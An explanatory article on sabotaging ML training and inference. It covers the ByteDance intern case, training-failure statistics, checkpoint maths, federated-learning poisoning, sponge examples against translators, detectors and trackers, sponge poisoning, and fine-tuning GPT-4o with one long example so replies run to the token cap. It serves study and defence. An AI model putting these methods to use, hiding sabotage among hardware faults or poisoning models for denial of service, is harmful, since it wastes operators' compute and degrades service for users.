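In October 2026, the former ByteDance intern gave his version on a podcast. He admitted interfering with a colleague's experiments but disputed much of the rest. A document by people who had worked on the affected projects then began to circulate, and three of them signed it with their real names. Ifeng compared the two accounts, which can be set beside ByteDance's statements from 2024:

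| | ByteDance, 2024 | Former intern, 2026 | Colleagues' document, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July | About ten days, with about five interventions | Four months |
| Method | Tampering with code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or stalled jobs | Altered training software, with files affecting sampling and gradients |
| Target | A research project | One fellow intern's jobs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
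| Motive | Unhappiness over resources | Retaliation against an intern who was stopping other people's jobs | Disputes the claim of retaliation |

LlamaGen was a research project run by interns on no more than 100 processors. Goku, a video-generation project that ByteDance launched in April 2024, was much larger and had support from the company's infrastructure engineers. Neither project was a chatbot, although news reports in 2024, including Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, often described the target as a large language model.

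According to the document, the discovery was partly luck. On 30 July 2024, a team member looking into an abnormal run noticed changes to one machine's copy of PyTorch, a standard software library for training. The changes were in the data loader, which feeds examples to the model. Login records showed that only one person other than its owner had used the machine. The next day, colleagues found files in the intern's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. The document also alleges that he had been attending the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong.

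Both sides have an interest in how the story is told. The colleagues cite logs and code, which are better evidence than recollection. Ifeng confirmed that the three signatories had worked at ByteDance, but this is stronger evidence of who they are than of the four-month figure. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to the document's new claims when the article appeared.

### How often training runs fail by themselves

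The team took months to find the cause partly because training runs break down often. The processors usually all work on the same update and have to wait for one another, so a single broken one can stop thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its largest language model of that year, reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 processors. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

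Of the 419 unplanned interruptions, faulty processors caused 148, faults in the processors' fast memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled almost all the recoveries and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. Dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones, gives one every 2.78 hours, which later papers often misreport as the run's rate of hardware failures.

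A year after the sabotage, ByteDance published figures on training failures in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures and restarts runs automatically. Over three months, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures, which produce an error message or another clear sign of the cause, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as a job that hangs without an error. Engineers also restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. These figures cover all jobs on the platform, most of them presumably small. On one job that ran for three months on 9,600 processors, up to 97% of the time was productive. An earlier ByteDance run on more than 10,000 processors needed over 100 recoveries in several weeks, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

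*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 processors, points out that failures become more frequent as clusters grow. If each processor failed as often as Meta's did, a run on 100,000 processors would stop about every half hour, and a run on 100 about every three weeks.

Sabotage is easier to hide in a larger run, where hardware failures are more frequent. The former intern says he stopped a job five times in ten days. In a run like Meta's, those five stops would be lost among nearly 80 unexpected interruptions over the same period. On 100 processors, they should stand out if hardware were the only other cause of failures, but research code changes constantly, and each change can introduce bugs.

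### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a crash, but each save also takes time. Let *C* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. The run spends a fraction *C/T* of its time saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once every *M*. The total fraction of time lost is about

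$$f(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero:

$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{2CM}$$

Putting this back into the first formula gives a minimum loss of $\sqrt{2C/M}$. The approximation works when *T* is much shorter than *M*.

Suppose saving a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as in Meta's run. The best interval between saves is then about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10% of its time. If a saboteur cuts the mean time between failures to an hour, the best interval falls to 11 minutes and the loss rises to about 18%. If engineers didn't notice and kept saving every 19 minutes, the run would lose about 21%.

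These figures leave out restart time, which can matter just as much. Wan and colleagues found that recovery often took more than ten minutes for jobs on around 10,000 processors. At ten minutes each, restarts would take up another 5% of the time with ordinary failures and 17% with hourly ones. In total, the run would lose about 35% of its time instead of about 15%, so the sabotage would waste about a fifth of the cluster's time.

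Faster saving makes crashes much less damaging. Older systems typically wrote a checkpoint to remote storage every 30 minutes or every 100 updates. ByteRobust keeps copies in the memory and local disks of the training machines, with backups on other machines, and does most of the copying while the processors are doing other work. It can save after every update while slowing training by less than 0.9%. With such a system, a crash destroys almost no work, so a saboteur who only causes crashes delays training by little more than the restart time.

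### Tampering that doesn't cause a crash

Frequent checkpoints help much less when a fault corrupts a run without stopping it. If someone changes the software so that it computes slightly wrong updates, the parameters drift, and every checkpoint saved after the change contains the drift. The engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering began, and they lose all the work done since. With the 19-minute interval, an ordinary crash loses about ten minutes of work on average, but if tampering goes undetected for ten days, all ten days of work are lost.

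Operators also need to have kept a checkpoint that old. Saving at that interval for ten days produces about 750 checkpoints, and each one often takes up terabytes for a large model. Operators can delete most of them as they go, but a few older ones, spaced further apart, are worth keeping for this situation.

The disagreement about what happened at ByteDance matters because it affects which results can be trusted. If the intern only stopped or stalled jobs, the checkpoints were sound and the victims lost time, but if he changed how the software sampled data or processed gradients, any result from the affected period is suspect, including results from experiments that seemed to finish normally.

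Staff lose time searching for the cause of a fault, in addition to the time lost to the fault itself. Ifeng reports that the Goku team spent May to July rereading logs, rerunning jobs and trying to reproduce faults on other machines. The faults were intermittent, so when training recovered after a change, nobody could be sure that the change had fixed it. When only a few machines in a large run show faults, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and ruling out each one takes another experiment.

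### Chips that compute wrong values

Faulty hardware can accidentally do the same kind of damage. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to such errors. That count excludes errors that never caused an interruption, so the true number could be higher.

According to Wan and colleagues, one bad chip can spoil a whole training run. Each group of processors computes a gradient from its own share of the training examples, and the software combines all the gradients before updating the model's parameters. A single corrupted gradient therefore affects the copy of the model on every machine, and its source is hard to trace because all the machines then look equally wrong.

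ByteRobust monitors training for sudden changes, such as a fivefold jump in the loss or a result that isn't a valid number. It could miss smaller errors, and by the time the loss jumps, the model is already partly damaged. Finding the faulty machine can then be slow. In one case the fault appeared only intermittently and with certain types of data, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible.

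For the hardest cases, ByteDance developed a test that finds a faulty machine by grouping the machines in two different ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system splits them into six groups of four consecutively numbered machines and reruns a reduced version of the job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 produces errors, the faulty machine is one of those four. The system then regroups the machines by taking every sixth one and runs the reduced job again. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 now produces errors, the faulty machine must be machine 13, the only one in both groups.

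Across 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of failures required this test. It depends on the fault staying in one machine, as faults from broken chips usually do. A person with access to several machines could cause faults in more than one or switch between them, so tools designed for accidental faults may well be less reliable against deliberate ones.

### Saboteurs in federated learning

In federated learning, the developers don't even own the machines. Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. In each round, every hospital trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a central server, which takes the average:

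$$\bar{u} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}{n}$$

Here $u_i$ is the update from participant *i*, and *n* is the number of participants. Suppose that for one parameter, nine hospitals send an update of +1 and the tenth sends −100. The average is −9.1, so the parameter moves far in the wrong direction. If this happens in every round, the model never converges, i.e. it never settles on parameters that work, and the honest hospitals waste their computing time. A plain average does not protect against this because one participant can outweigh any number of others by sending a large enough value.

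Federated learning can also produce a model that converges but has flaws that are hard to notice, which harms its users at inference. Preventing convergence harms the participants immediately, and they will notice. If the server waits for every update before starting the next round, one participant can also stall training for everyone by sending nothing, so the server needs a deadline.

The usual remedy for extreme updates is robust averaging. The server can take the median of each parameter's updates, which is still +1 in the example, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. It can also cap the size of any single update. The median remains reliable as long as honest participants are a clear majority and roughly agree.

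However, honest participants' updates may differ. A children's hospital will send different updates from a hospital that mostly treats the elderly, so a server that discards unusual updates may produce a model that works badly for children. Attackers can also keep their updates within the normal range and push slightly in the same direction every round, which slows training without producing outliers. Filters for poisoned data involve much the same trade-off.

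Robust averaging could in principle protect a company's own cluster from faulty chips, but comparing gradients one by one would add work to every update. Training on thousands of processors depends heavily on combining gradients quickly, so a developer who controls the machines would probably do better to find the bad one and remove it.

### Keeping a training run safe from insiders

The first step is access control, which limits who can log in to a machine and what they can change. If the colleagues' document is right, an intern at ByteDance could alter software on a machine used for someone else's training run. Researchers who share a cluster need to start jobs on it, but they rarely need to edit the software that other people's jobs run on. Login records helped the team identify a suspect, and such records are more useful if the people they cover can't edit them.

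Code review, in which a second engineer reads each change before it takes effect, catches mistakes and some sabotage. ByteRobust stores the changes that engineers make through its update system, so they can trace and undo them. In the 19 large jobs, undoing recent changes resolved 9.2% of failures. But someone who edits files directly on a machine bypasses review, and the PyTorch code seems to have been altered this way.

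Signed jobs address this gap. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone changes the signed files. Before a job starts, each machine checks the signature on the training code and the libraries it uses, and does not run anything that fails the check. The check must be repeated during a long run, and it must cover the libraries because a check of the training code alone would have missed the change to PyTorch. Reinstalling the software from a signed copy at each restart would also remove unauthorised changes, but would slow the restart. ByteRobust normally leaves the installed software in place when engineers update their code, which makes such restarts up to 11 times faster.

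Reproducible restarts help engineers find when tampering began. If the same checkpoint, code and data always give exactly the same numbers, engineers can rerun part of the training on clean machines and compare the results. Wan and colleagues mention that ByteDance already does something like this after performance improvements, going back several updates to check that the loss matches bit for bit. To search for tampering, engineers could rerun a stretch from the middle of the suspect period, then move earlier or later depending on whether the numbers match. If the tampering had been continuous, about ten reruns would find its start among 750 checkpoints. Tampering that came and went, as the faults in the Goku project did, could take far longer to trace.

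## Inputs that slowed a translation service, 2020

Data poisoning and sabotage require access to a model during training. An attacker can also slow down a finished model by sending it inputs that take an unusual amount of work to process. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sponge Examples* (2020) on translators, text classifiers and image classifiers, including a commercial translation service run by Microsoft. They describe it as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning component of a system, rather than on the network and servers around it.

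Anyone can make a translation service use a lot of computation by sending it a whole book, but the operator can prevent this by limiting the length of requests. A sponge example gets past such a limit because it is no longer than an ordinary input.

### The energy gap

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "energy gap" for the difference between a model's average cost and its worst cost on inputs of equal size. The energy used is power multiplied by time:

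$$E = (P_{\text{static}} + P_{\text{dynamic}}) \times t$$

Static power is the power a chip draws when idle, and dynamic power rises with the chip's activity. Someone who can only send inputs can increase the running time *t* by making the model run more steps, or increase the dynamic power by keeping more of the chip busy.

The gap exists because engineers design hardware and software to handle typical inputs efficiently, which does little for the worst ones. *How to jam neural networks*, the researchers' blog post on Light Blue Touchpaper, warns that some custom AI chips widen the gap.

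### More tokens from the same number of letters

One cause of the gap is that inputs of the same length can need different amounts of computation. A translation model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are common words and word fragments, and it splits any other word into several tokens. The paper's example is "Athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, which has 16 letters and splits into four tokens. One typing mistake raises this to seven, and replacing every other letter with a slash raises it to 16, one for each character.

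| Version of the word | Characters | Tokens | Relative cost if cost grows with the square of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| One typing mistake | 16 | 7 | about 3 |
| Every other letter replaced by a slash | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Only the attention computation grows that fast, so the actual increase for the last version would be between 4 and 16 times.

The output can add much more delay, because every extra token takes another decoding step, and confusing text can make the model keep generating tokens long after a normal translation would have ended. Shumailov and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown in language models to these longer inputs and outputs.

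### Multiplications that a chip can skip

The other cause of the gap is sparsity, the share of values inside a network that are zero. Many networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, *x*), which turns every negative value into zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some chips skip those multiplications and avoid fetching the numbers from memory. Avoiding the fetches saves most of the energy. The researchers assumed that their simulated chip uses 1,950 picojoules to fetch a number and 3.7 to multiply it.

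An input that activates more neurons leaves fewer zeros to skip, so it takes more computation. This works only on hardware that skips zeros. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros automatically.

### Searching for expensive inputs

The researchers found most of their sponge examples with an evolutionary search. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much time or energy each one takes, and keeps the tenth that take the most. It then combines parts of those inputs, makes some random changes and repeats. On text, the search began inserting backslashes, which break words into more tokens, without being programmed to. Most searches improved little after 100 rounds.

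"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" considers three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can calculate how many operations an input needs. A querying black-box attacker knows neither, but can send as many inputs as they like and time the responses or measure the energy used. A blind attacker also knows neither and can't take these measurements, so they have to reuse sponge examples found on another model.

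The table shows results for the white-box attacker on a graphics processor, as multiples of those for ordinary text of the same length. The last column is for random text, which requires no search.

| Task | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge | Energy, random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (2018 model) | 30.8 | 26.5 | 1.4 |
| English to Russian | 26.4 | 22.9 | 2.8 |
| English to French | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
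| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 26.6 | 20.6 | 13.5 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

For the English-to-German model, the energy for one input rose from about 28 joules to 875. The size of the increase depends heavily on the task. The last two rows use the same underlying language model, RoBERTa, and the longest inputs tested, but the energy increase was more than ten times as large for pronouns as for grammar. Random text also used a lot of energy on every task. On the pronoun task its effect was about half that of the optimised inputs, so an attacker could raise energy use there without any preparation.

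Sponge examples worked well on different hardware but much less well on different models. The researchers took examples designed for an English-to-German translator from 2016 and measured their effect on a central processor, a graphics processor and the simulated chip. The examples multiplied time or energy by 26 to 43 on that translator, but by only 1.6 to 3.3 on three others. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service uses should therefore expect a much weaker effect.

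Small differences in these measurements may not be meaningful, because in some black-box tests the energy and time varied up to tenfold between two similar servers. Some of the attacks also overheated the graphics processor enough that it slowed itself down, and a few crashed its driver software.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues then tried the querying attack on Microsoft Azure's translation service without knowing what model it used. They limited inputs to 50 characters, although the service accepted up to 10,000, and guided the search by response time alone. In four successive runs, the search found inputs that took far longer than ordinary text. The slowest took about 6 seconds, 6,000 times the usual time of about 1 millisecond. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

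The researchers paid for about 200,000 queries for their experiments. They sent them one at a time when it was night at the data centre, when electricity was cheaper and cooling easier. They reported the problem to Microsoft and shared a draft of their paper. The researchers and Microsoft then added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US research organisation.

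The factor of 6,000 probably overstates the extra work. It compares the slowest response with a baseline of 1 millisecond, which is very fast for a neural translator. On the researchers' own graphics processor, ordinary sentences took roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds. The researchers suspected that Azure stored earlier answers, because slow inputs seemed to become fast when resent. If stored answers also explain the baseline, 50 milliseconds might be a fairer one, which would make the increase 120-fold. In their survey, Gu and colleagues warn more generally that a very large ratio may reflect a tiny baseline.

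The test also didn't show that anyone else lost service. The researchers sent requests one at a time and didn't try to fill the service's capacity. They couldn't measure the energy used in Microsoft's data centre, but inferred from their own experiments that it had also risen by a factor of thousands.

Suppose a service has 1,000 processors, each handling one request at a time. To keep them all busy, an attacker would need to send roughly 167 six-second requests per second, compared with 20,000 ordinary requests of 50 milliseconds each. That is far fewer, but still a lot of traffic from one account. Shumailov and colleagues argue that limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because sponge examples increase the work without adding requests. Such limits would still make it harder to search for sponge examples.

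### Setting a cut-off

The researchers propose a simple defence. Before releasing a model, the operator measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs take and sets a cut-off. If a request reaches the cut-off, the system stops working on it and returns an error.

The paper's measurements suggest that a cut-off on energy per request could work well for translation. On the simulated chip, an ordinary input to the 2018 English-to-German model used about 1,620 millijoules, with a standard deviation of about 350, while a sponge example used about 49,600. A cut-off at five times the ordinary average would be 18 standard deviations above it, and would limit a sponge example to 5 times the average energy, down from about 30. An attacker could still use the full allowance on every request before getting the error.

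But the ordinary inputs in this test were all equally short, unlike real traffic. If one legitimate request in a thousand exceeds the cut-off, a service with a million requests a day will wrongly reject a thousand of them. Those would probably include texts full of chemical names and texts in languages that the model splits into many tokens, so the same users might be refused repeatedly.

Time limits can also cause problems when several inputs share a processor. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on object detectors, describes systems that process images in batches and skip the rest of a batch when time runs out. One slow image can then leave other users without results. The paper also notes that an operator has to choose a new time limit for each type of hardware.

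A self-driving car must detect what is in front of it, so an error message is of little use. Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing such systems for the worst case and giving them a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane while alerting the driver. This makes the attack less dangerous, but an attacker who can trigger the fallback can still stop the car. In slides for a 2021 conference, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that it was "not clear how to defend systems against Sponge examples".

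### Why image classifiers are hard to slow down

The attack barely affected image classifiers. On the simulated chip, even the most energy-intensive images took only 1–3% more energy to process than ordinary photographs. A later study cited in the survey by Gu and colleagues also found increases of at most about 3%, and could not reproduce the original results.

An image classifier usually resizes every picture to the same dimensions and produces a single set of scores, so the number of steps hardly varies. The attacker can only reduce sparsity, and there isn't much to gain. With ordinary photographs, skipping zeros reduced the energy used by ResNet-18, a standard classifier, to 87% of what it would otherwise have been. Even an image that cancelled the whole saving would increase the cost by only

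$$\frac{1}{0.87} - 1 \approx 15\%$$

Among the seven classifiers tested, DenseNet-161 benefited most from skipping zeros, and its ceiling was about 41%.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, worked out why some images activate more neurons than others. The most expensive images had large areas of flat colour. The first layers of a classifier look for patterns such as edges, and a flat area contains none, so their outputs are all close to zero. The next step, batch normalisation, shifts and rescales the outputs before ReLU removes the negative ones. An output *x* survives if

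$$x > \mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where μ and σ are the average and variance recorded during training, β and γ are learned parameters, and ε is a small constant. This threshold is often slightly below zero. If it is −0.1, for example, a flat image with outputs between −0.05 and 0.05 keeps all of them, while a detailed image with outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2 loses almost half.

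An attacker doesn't need a long search. The earlier methods took 23 to 136 minutes to produce one image, but Müller and Quiring achieved similar results almost instantly by generating nearly uniform images. In ResNet-18, these raised the share of active neurons after ReLU from 59% to 71%. Across the seven classifiers, the increase was 5 to 12 percentage points. Larger increases were hard to achieve because the input has less influence on deeper layers and no single image matches all the patterns a network detects. Photographs of the sky or of underwater scenes can have a similar effect by accident.

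Sparsity matters more in spiking neural networks, which save energy by sending pulses only when needed. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tests attacks on them. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, inputs designed one at a time increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged. A single pattern applied to every input increased it by only 1.09 to 1.24 times. The energy figures were estimates for a low-power chip, not direct measurements.

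Image models are also easier to slow down if the amount of computation depends on the picture. Some networks, for example, stop early once the confidence score for an answer is high enough. The survey describes an attack called DeepSloth on a system that handled easy images on a small device and sent the rest to the cloud. The attack made the device send at least 96% of images to the cloud. On one set of images, this raised the average response time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.

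Attackers who can interfere with training can also produce a model that is less sparse on ordinary inputs, which is called sponge poisoning.

### Flooding an object detector with phantom objects

Object detectors, which find and label objects in a picture, have a different weakness. A detector first proposes many boxes that might contain objects, often several around the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and removes duplicates. Comparing every pair of *n* boxes takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000.

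In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues first tried the original sponge attack on YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. It failed because most of the network's internal values were already non-zero. They then designed a pattern that could be added to any video frame to make the detector propose thousands of phantom objects. This increased processing time by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the real objects. In a video test, the speed fell from about 40 frames per second to 16.

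Chen and colleagues achieved a larger slowdown by designing each image individually. On a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, the average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds. On three larger graphics processors it rose by a factor of about 3 to 6, for example from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, and the attack also ruined the detector's accuracy.

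A later re-test, *Latency NMS Attacks*, found that four published attacks, including those of Shapira and Chen and their colleagues, didn't produce the claimed delays in realistic conditions or work on models other than the one they were designed for. All three defences tested worked. The survey by Gu and colleagues adds that the conclusion about hardware came from timing the duplicate-removal step on artificial boxes, without running each attack on each device. On an ordinary central processor, one older version of YOLO could still take up to 2 seconds.

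The survey also points out a flaw in one of the defences, which limits how many objects the detector reports. With the limit lowered from 300 to 10, the detector reported only 6 to 8 objects under attack. But it applies the limit after the slow step of comparing boxes, so it still compares just as many. The limit would save time only if it applied to the boxes before the comparison, and a strict limit there may remove real objects.

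Another option is to train the detector on attack images so that it proposes fewer phantom objects. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang et al., 2025) used this method to raise an attacked detector's speed from 13 frames per second back to 43 on a similar small computer.

### Delays further down the line

Some newer detectors don't need to remove duplicate boxes. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks left the speed of three such detectors almost unchanged, but could still slow the tracking software that follows objects from frame to frame. The tracker has to match each detected object with those it already knows, so phantom objects add work. Total processing time rose by 9–47% with a barely visible pattern and a common tracker, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. A pattern four times as strong, tested with a different tracker, increased the time 13.5-fold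 and made every frame late. Limiting the number of objects sent to the tracker largely restored the speed, but also discarded some genuine detections.

Slowing one component a lot doesn't slow the whole system by the same factor. If a component normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *k* times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

$$1 + f(k - 1)$$

An earlier attack, SlowTrack, made the tracking step 454 times slower on average but the whole camera system only 28 times slower, according to the survey. This would make sense if tracking normally takes about 6% of the total time. In simulations, the attack still caused a car to crash about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

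Most of these experiments changed the image files directly, which an attacker on the street can't do. In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues used a projector instead, and their longest delay was 8.1 seconds, according to the survey. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked cars that share sensor data with one another. In tests on real vehicles, malicious messages increased the processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and the attack succeeded every time. The attacker doesn't need to change the camera's view but has to be able to send data that the other cars will accept.

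## Models trained to be slow or never to stop

A sponge example slows a model down only while the attacker keeps sending it. An attacker who can interfere with training can make the model waste energy or time when ordinary people use it, without having to send it anything.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train image classifiers to waste energy. In the paper's scenario, a company that can't afford to train a model pays a contractor to do it. The company supplies the data and describes the model it wants. It then tests the finished model on images the contractor has never seen, and uses it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest contractor therefore has to deliver an accurate model, but can make it waste energy if the company doesn't measure its energy use.

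### Rewarding active neurons

The attack targets chips that skip multiplications by zero. Ordinary training looks for parameters *w* that minimise the loss *L*. The contractor subtracts a second term:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w)\ -\ \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

*D* is the whole training set, with images *x* and labels *y*, and *P* is the part for which the attacker controls the training updates. *E* estimates how many of the network's activations (the values its neurons produce) are not zero. Because of the minus sign, training can lower the total by making more neurons active. λ sets how much this counts relative to accuracy. The attacker doesn't change any images or labels, so searching the training data would not reveal the attack.

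*E* has to be an estimate because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a plain count jumps from 0 to 1. For each activation φ, Cinà and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{\varphi^2}{\varphi^2+\sigma}$$

and add up the results over the whole network. The constant σ is very small. With σ = 0.0001, which they used for several models, an activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.01 counts as 0.5 and one of 0.1 counts as 0.99. A weak signal therefore earns nearly the full reward, and making it stronger gains almost nothing.

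This is largely why accuracy can survive. The chip has to do the multiplication whether the activation is 0.1 or 10, but a small activation needn't change the classifier's answer much, and the ordinary loss still trains the model to answer correctly. Cinà and colleagues also tried rewarding the size of the activations, as Shumailov and colleagues had done for sponge examples. This strengthened neurons that were already active without activating others. It also conflicted with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps parameters small. Energy use mostly fell, and one model's accuracy on photographs of faces dropped from 77% to 19%.

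They tested the successful version on two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger VGG16, with three sets of images: small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). The attacker controlled 5% or 15% of the training updates, and the table shows results for 15% and the larger values of λ. The energy ratio is the energy a model uses on a simulated zero-skipping chip, divided by what it would use without skipping, so a ratio of 1 means that skipping saves no energy.

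| Images and model | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 23% |
| Objects, VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 30% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 26% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 35% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 46% |
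| Faces, VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 57% |

In the last row, skipping zeros saved 37% of the energy before the attack and less than 2% after it. The attack could have raised energy use by at most 1/0.627 − 1, or about 59%. Attackers who controlled only 5% of the updates did almost as well, raising energy use by 22% to 56%. Accuracy on faces rose slightly. Cinà and colleagues suggest that spreading the work over more neurons lets each parameter stay smaller, which may help the model generalise.

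The attacker has to tune λ and σ to get results this good. When other researchers later ran the same attack with one setting for every model, VGG16's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 88% to 74%, and a customer who tested the model would probably have rejected it.

### Editing a finished model

Sponge poisoning requires the attacker to take part in training from the start. In *The SpongeNet Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) instead changed a model that somebody else had already trained. Their attack alters biases, which are constants added to a neuron's output before the network turns negative values into zeros. Raising a bias pushes more values above zero. The attacker runs a few images through the model to find the biases with the most negative outputs, then raises each one in small steps. If a step lowers energy use or reduces accuracy too much, the attacker undoes it. The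 attack increased energy use by up to 11%.

The three researchers renamed the attack in the final version of their paper, *The SkipSponge attack* (2025). In that version, it raised energy use by between 1.4% and 13.1%, with lost accuracy limited to about 5 percentage points. For classifiers of photographs and traffic signs, sponge poisoning raised energy use by 14–39%, compared with 1–7% for the edits. But the edits need far less access. With five training images, they raised VGG16's energy use by 3.3%, compared with 4.0% with 500. An attacker could download a popular model, edit it and upload the altered copy for others to use. An employee could do the same to a company's own model.

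An increase of a few per cent would hardly keep anyone from using a service, but it would add to the electricity bill and could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Tests on phones

Almost all of these figures come from the same simulated chip. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, nobody had built the zero-skipping designs cited in the earlier sponge papers as actual chips. On ordinary graphics processors, which generally can't skip zeros, a sponge-poisoned model should use about as much energy as a clean one. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, clean models already used close to the maximum energy, so an attack could add very little.

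Some phone chips skip zeros. Samsung's Exynos 9820, for example, is about three times as energy-efficient when 75% of a network's parameters are zero, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Sponge poisoning removes zeros from the activations, not the parameters, so it isn't clear how much it would affect this chip.

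Wang and colleagues tested two Qualcomm chips by making phones classify images continuously, in flight mode and with the screen dimmed. On the newer Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a clean model used 16% of the battery and the two most heavily poisoned versions used 20% and 21%. On the older Snapdragon 845, the clean model used 16% and the poisoned ones used 18–19%, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They suggest that newer chips are more vulnerable because their accelerators are more advanced.

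Their other measurements make the effect look smaller. After the phone had warmed up, the most heavily poisoned model drew about 12% more power than the clean one but finished about 9% sooner, which works out to only about 2% more energy. Phones also slow their processors when they get hot, which makes comparisons harder. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, another 2023 study, by Paul and Kourtellis, found that sponge poisoning made models 13% slower on average and drained the battery 15% faster on low-end phones. That seems to conflict with the idea that newer chips are the most exposed.

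There is therefore reasonably good evidence that sponge poisoning wastes energy on suitable hardware, but little evidence that it noticeably slows inference. Hardware for spiking neural networks may be a better target because it depends more on sparsity. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* reviews earlier work, including attacks on these networks' parameters.

### One example that removes a length limit

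Language models are easier to slow down, because each extra token takes time on any hardware. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) considered robots that take spoken commands. The misspellings and odd symbols in sponge examples are hard to say aloud, so an attacker would have to ask for a very long answer in plain words. The researchers tried 125 such requests on seven models, such as counting to 16,000 or writing an enormous article. Most models refused or stopped early, and average answers stayed below 2,000 tokens.

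Gao and colleagues suspected that models learn how long an answer can be from the examples used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ten examples, the minimum OpenAI allowed. Nine were ordinary, and one was a request to repeat something, followed by a long repetitive answer. The longer they made this example, the longer the model's answers to other repetition requests became.

The researchers then made the example as long as the model's output cap of 16,384 tokens. After this change, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ran to the cap on all 100 test requests for repetition, regardless of the number of repetitions requested. Versions fine-tuned on ten clean examples had averaged 489 and 584 tokens on these requests. The attack cost less than a dollar. It didn't affect answers to ordinary questions, which averaged about 316 tokens for the attacked GPT-4o and 321 for the clean version, with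 the same quality score.

The attack is narrow, however. A single counting example worked less reliably, and examples of long articles or computer code didn't produce runaway answers at all. The model seems to have learned to continue simple patterns indefinitely rather than to give long answers in general. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat a word thousands of times, so the attacker would normally have to send such requests themselves.

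### Suppressing the end of an answer

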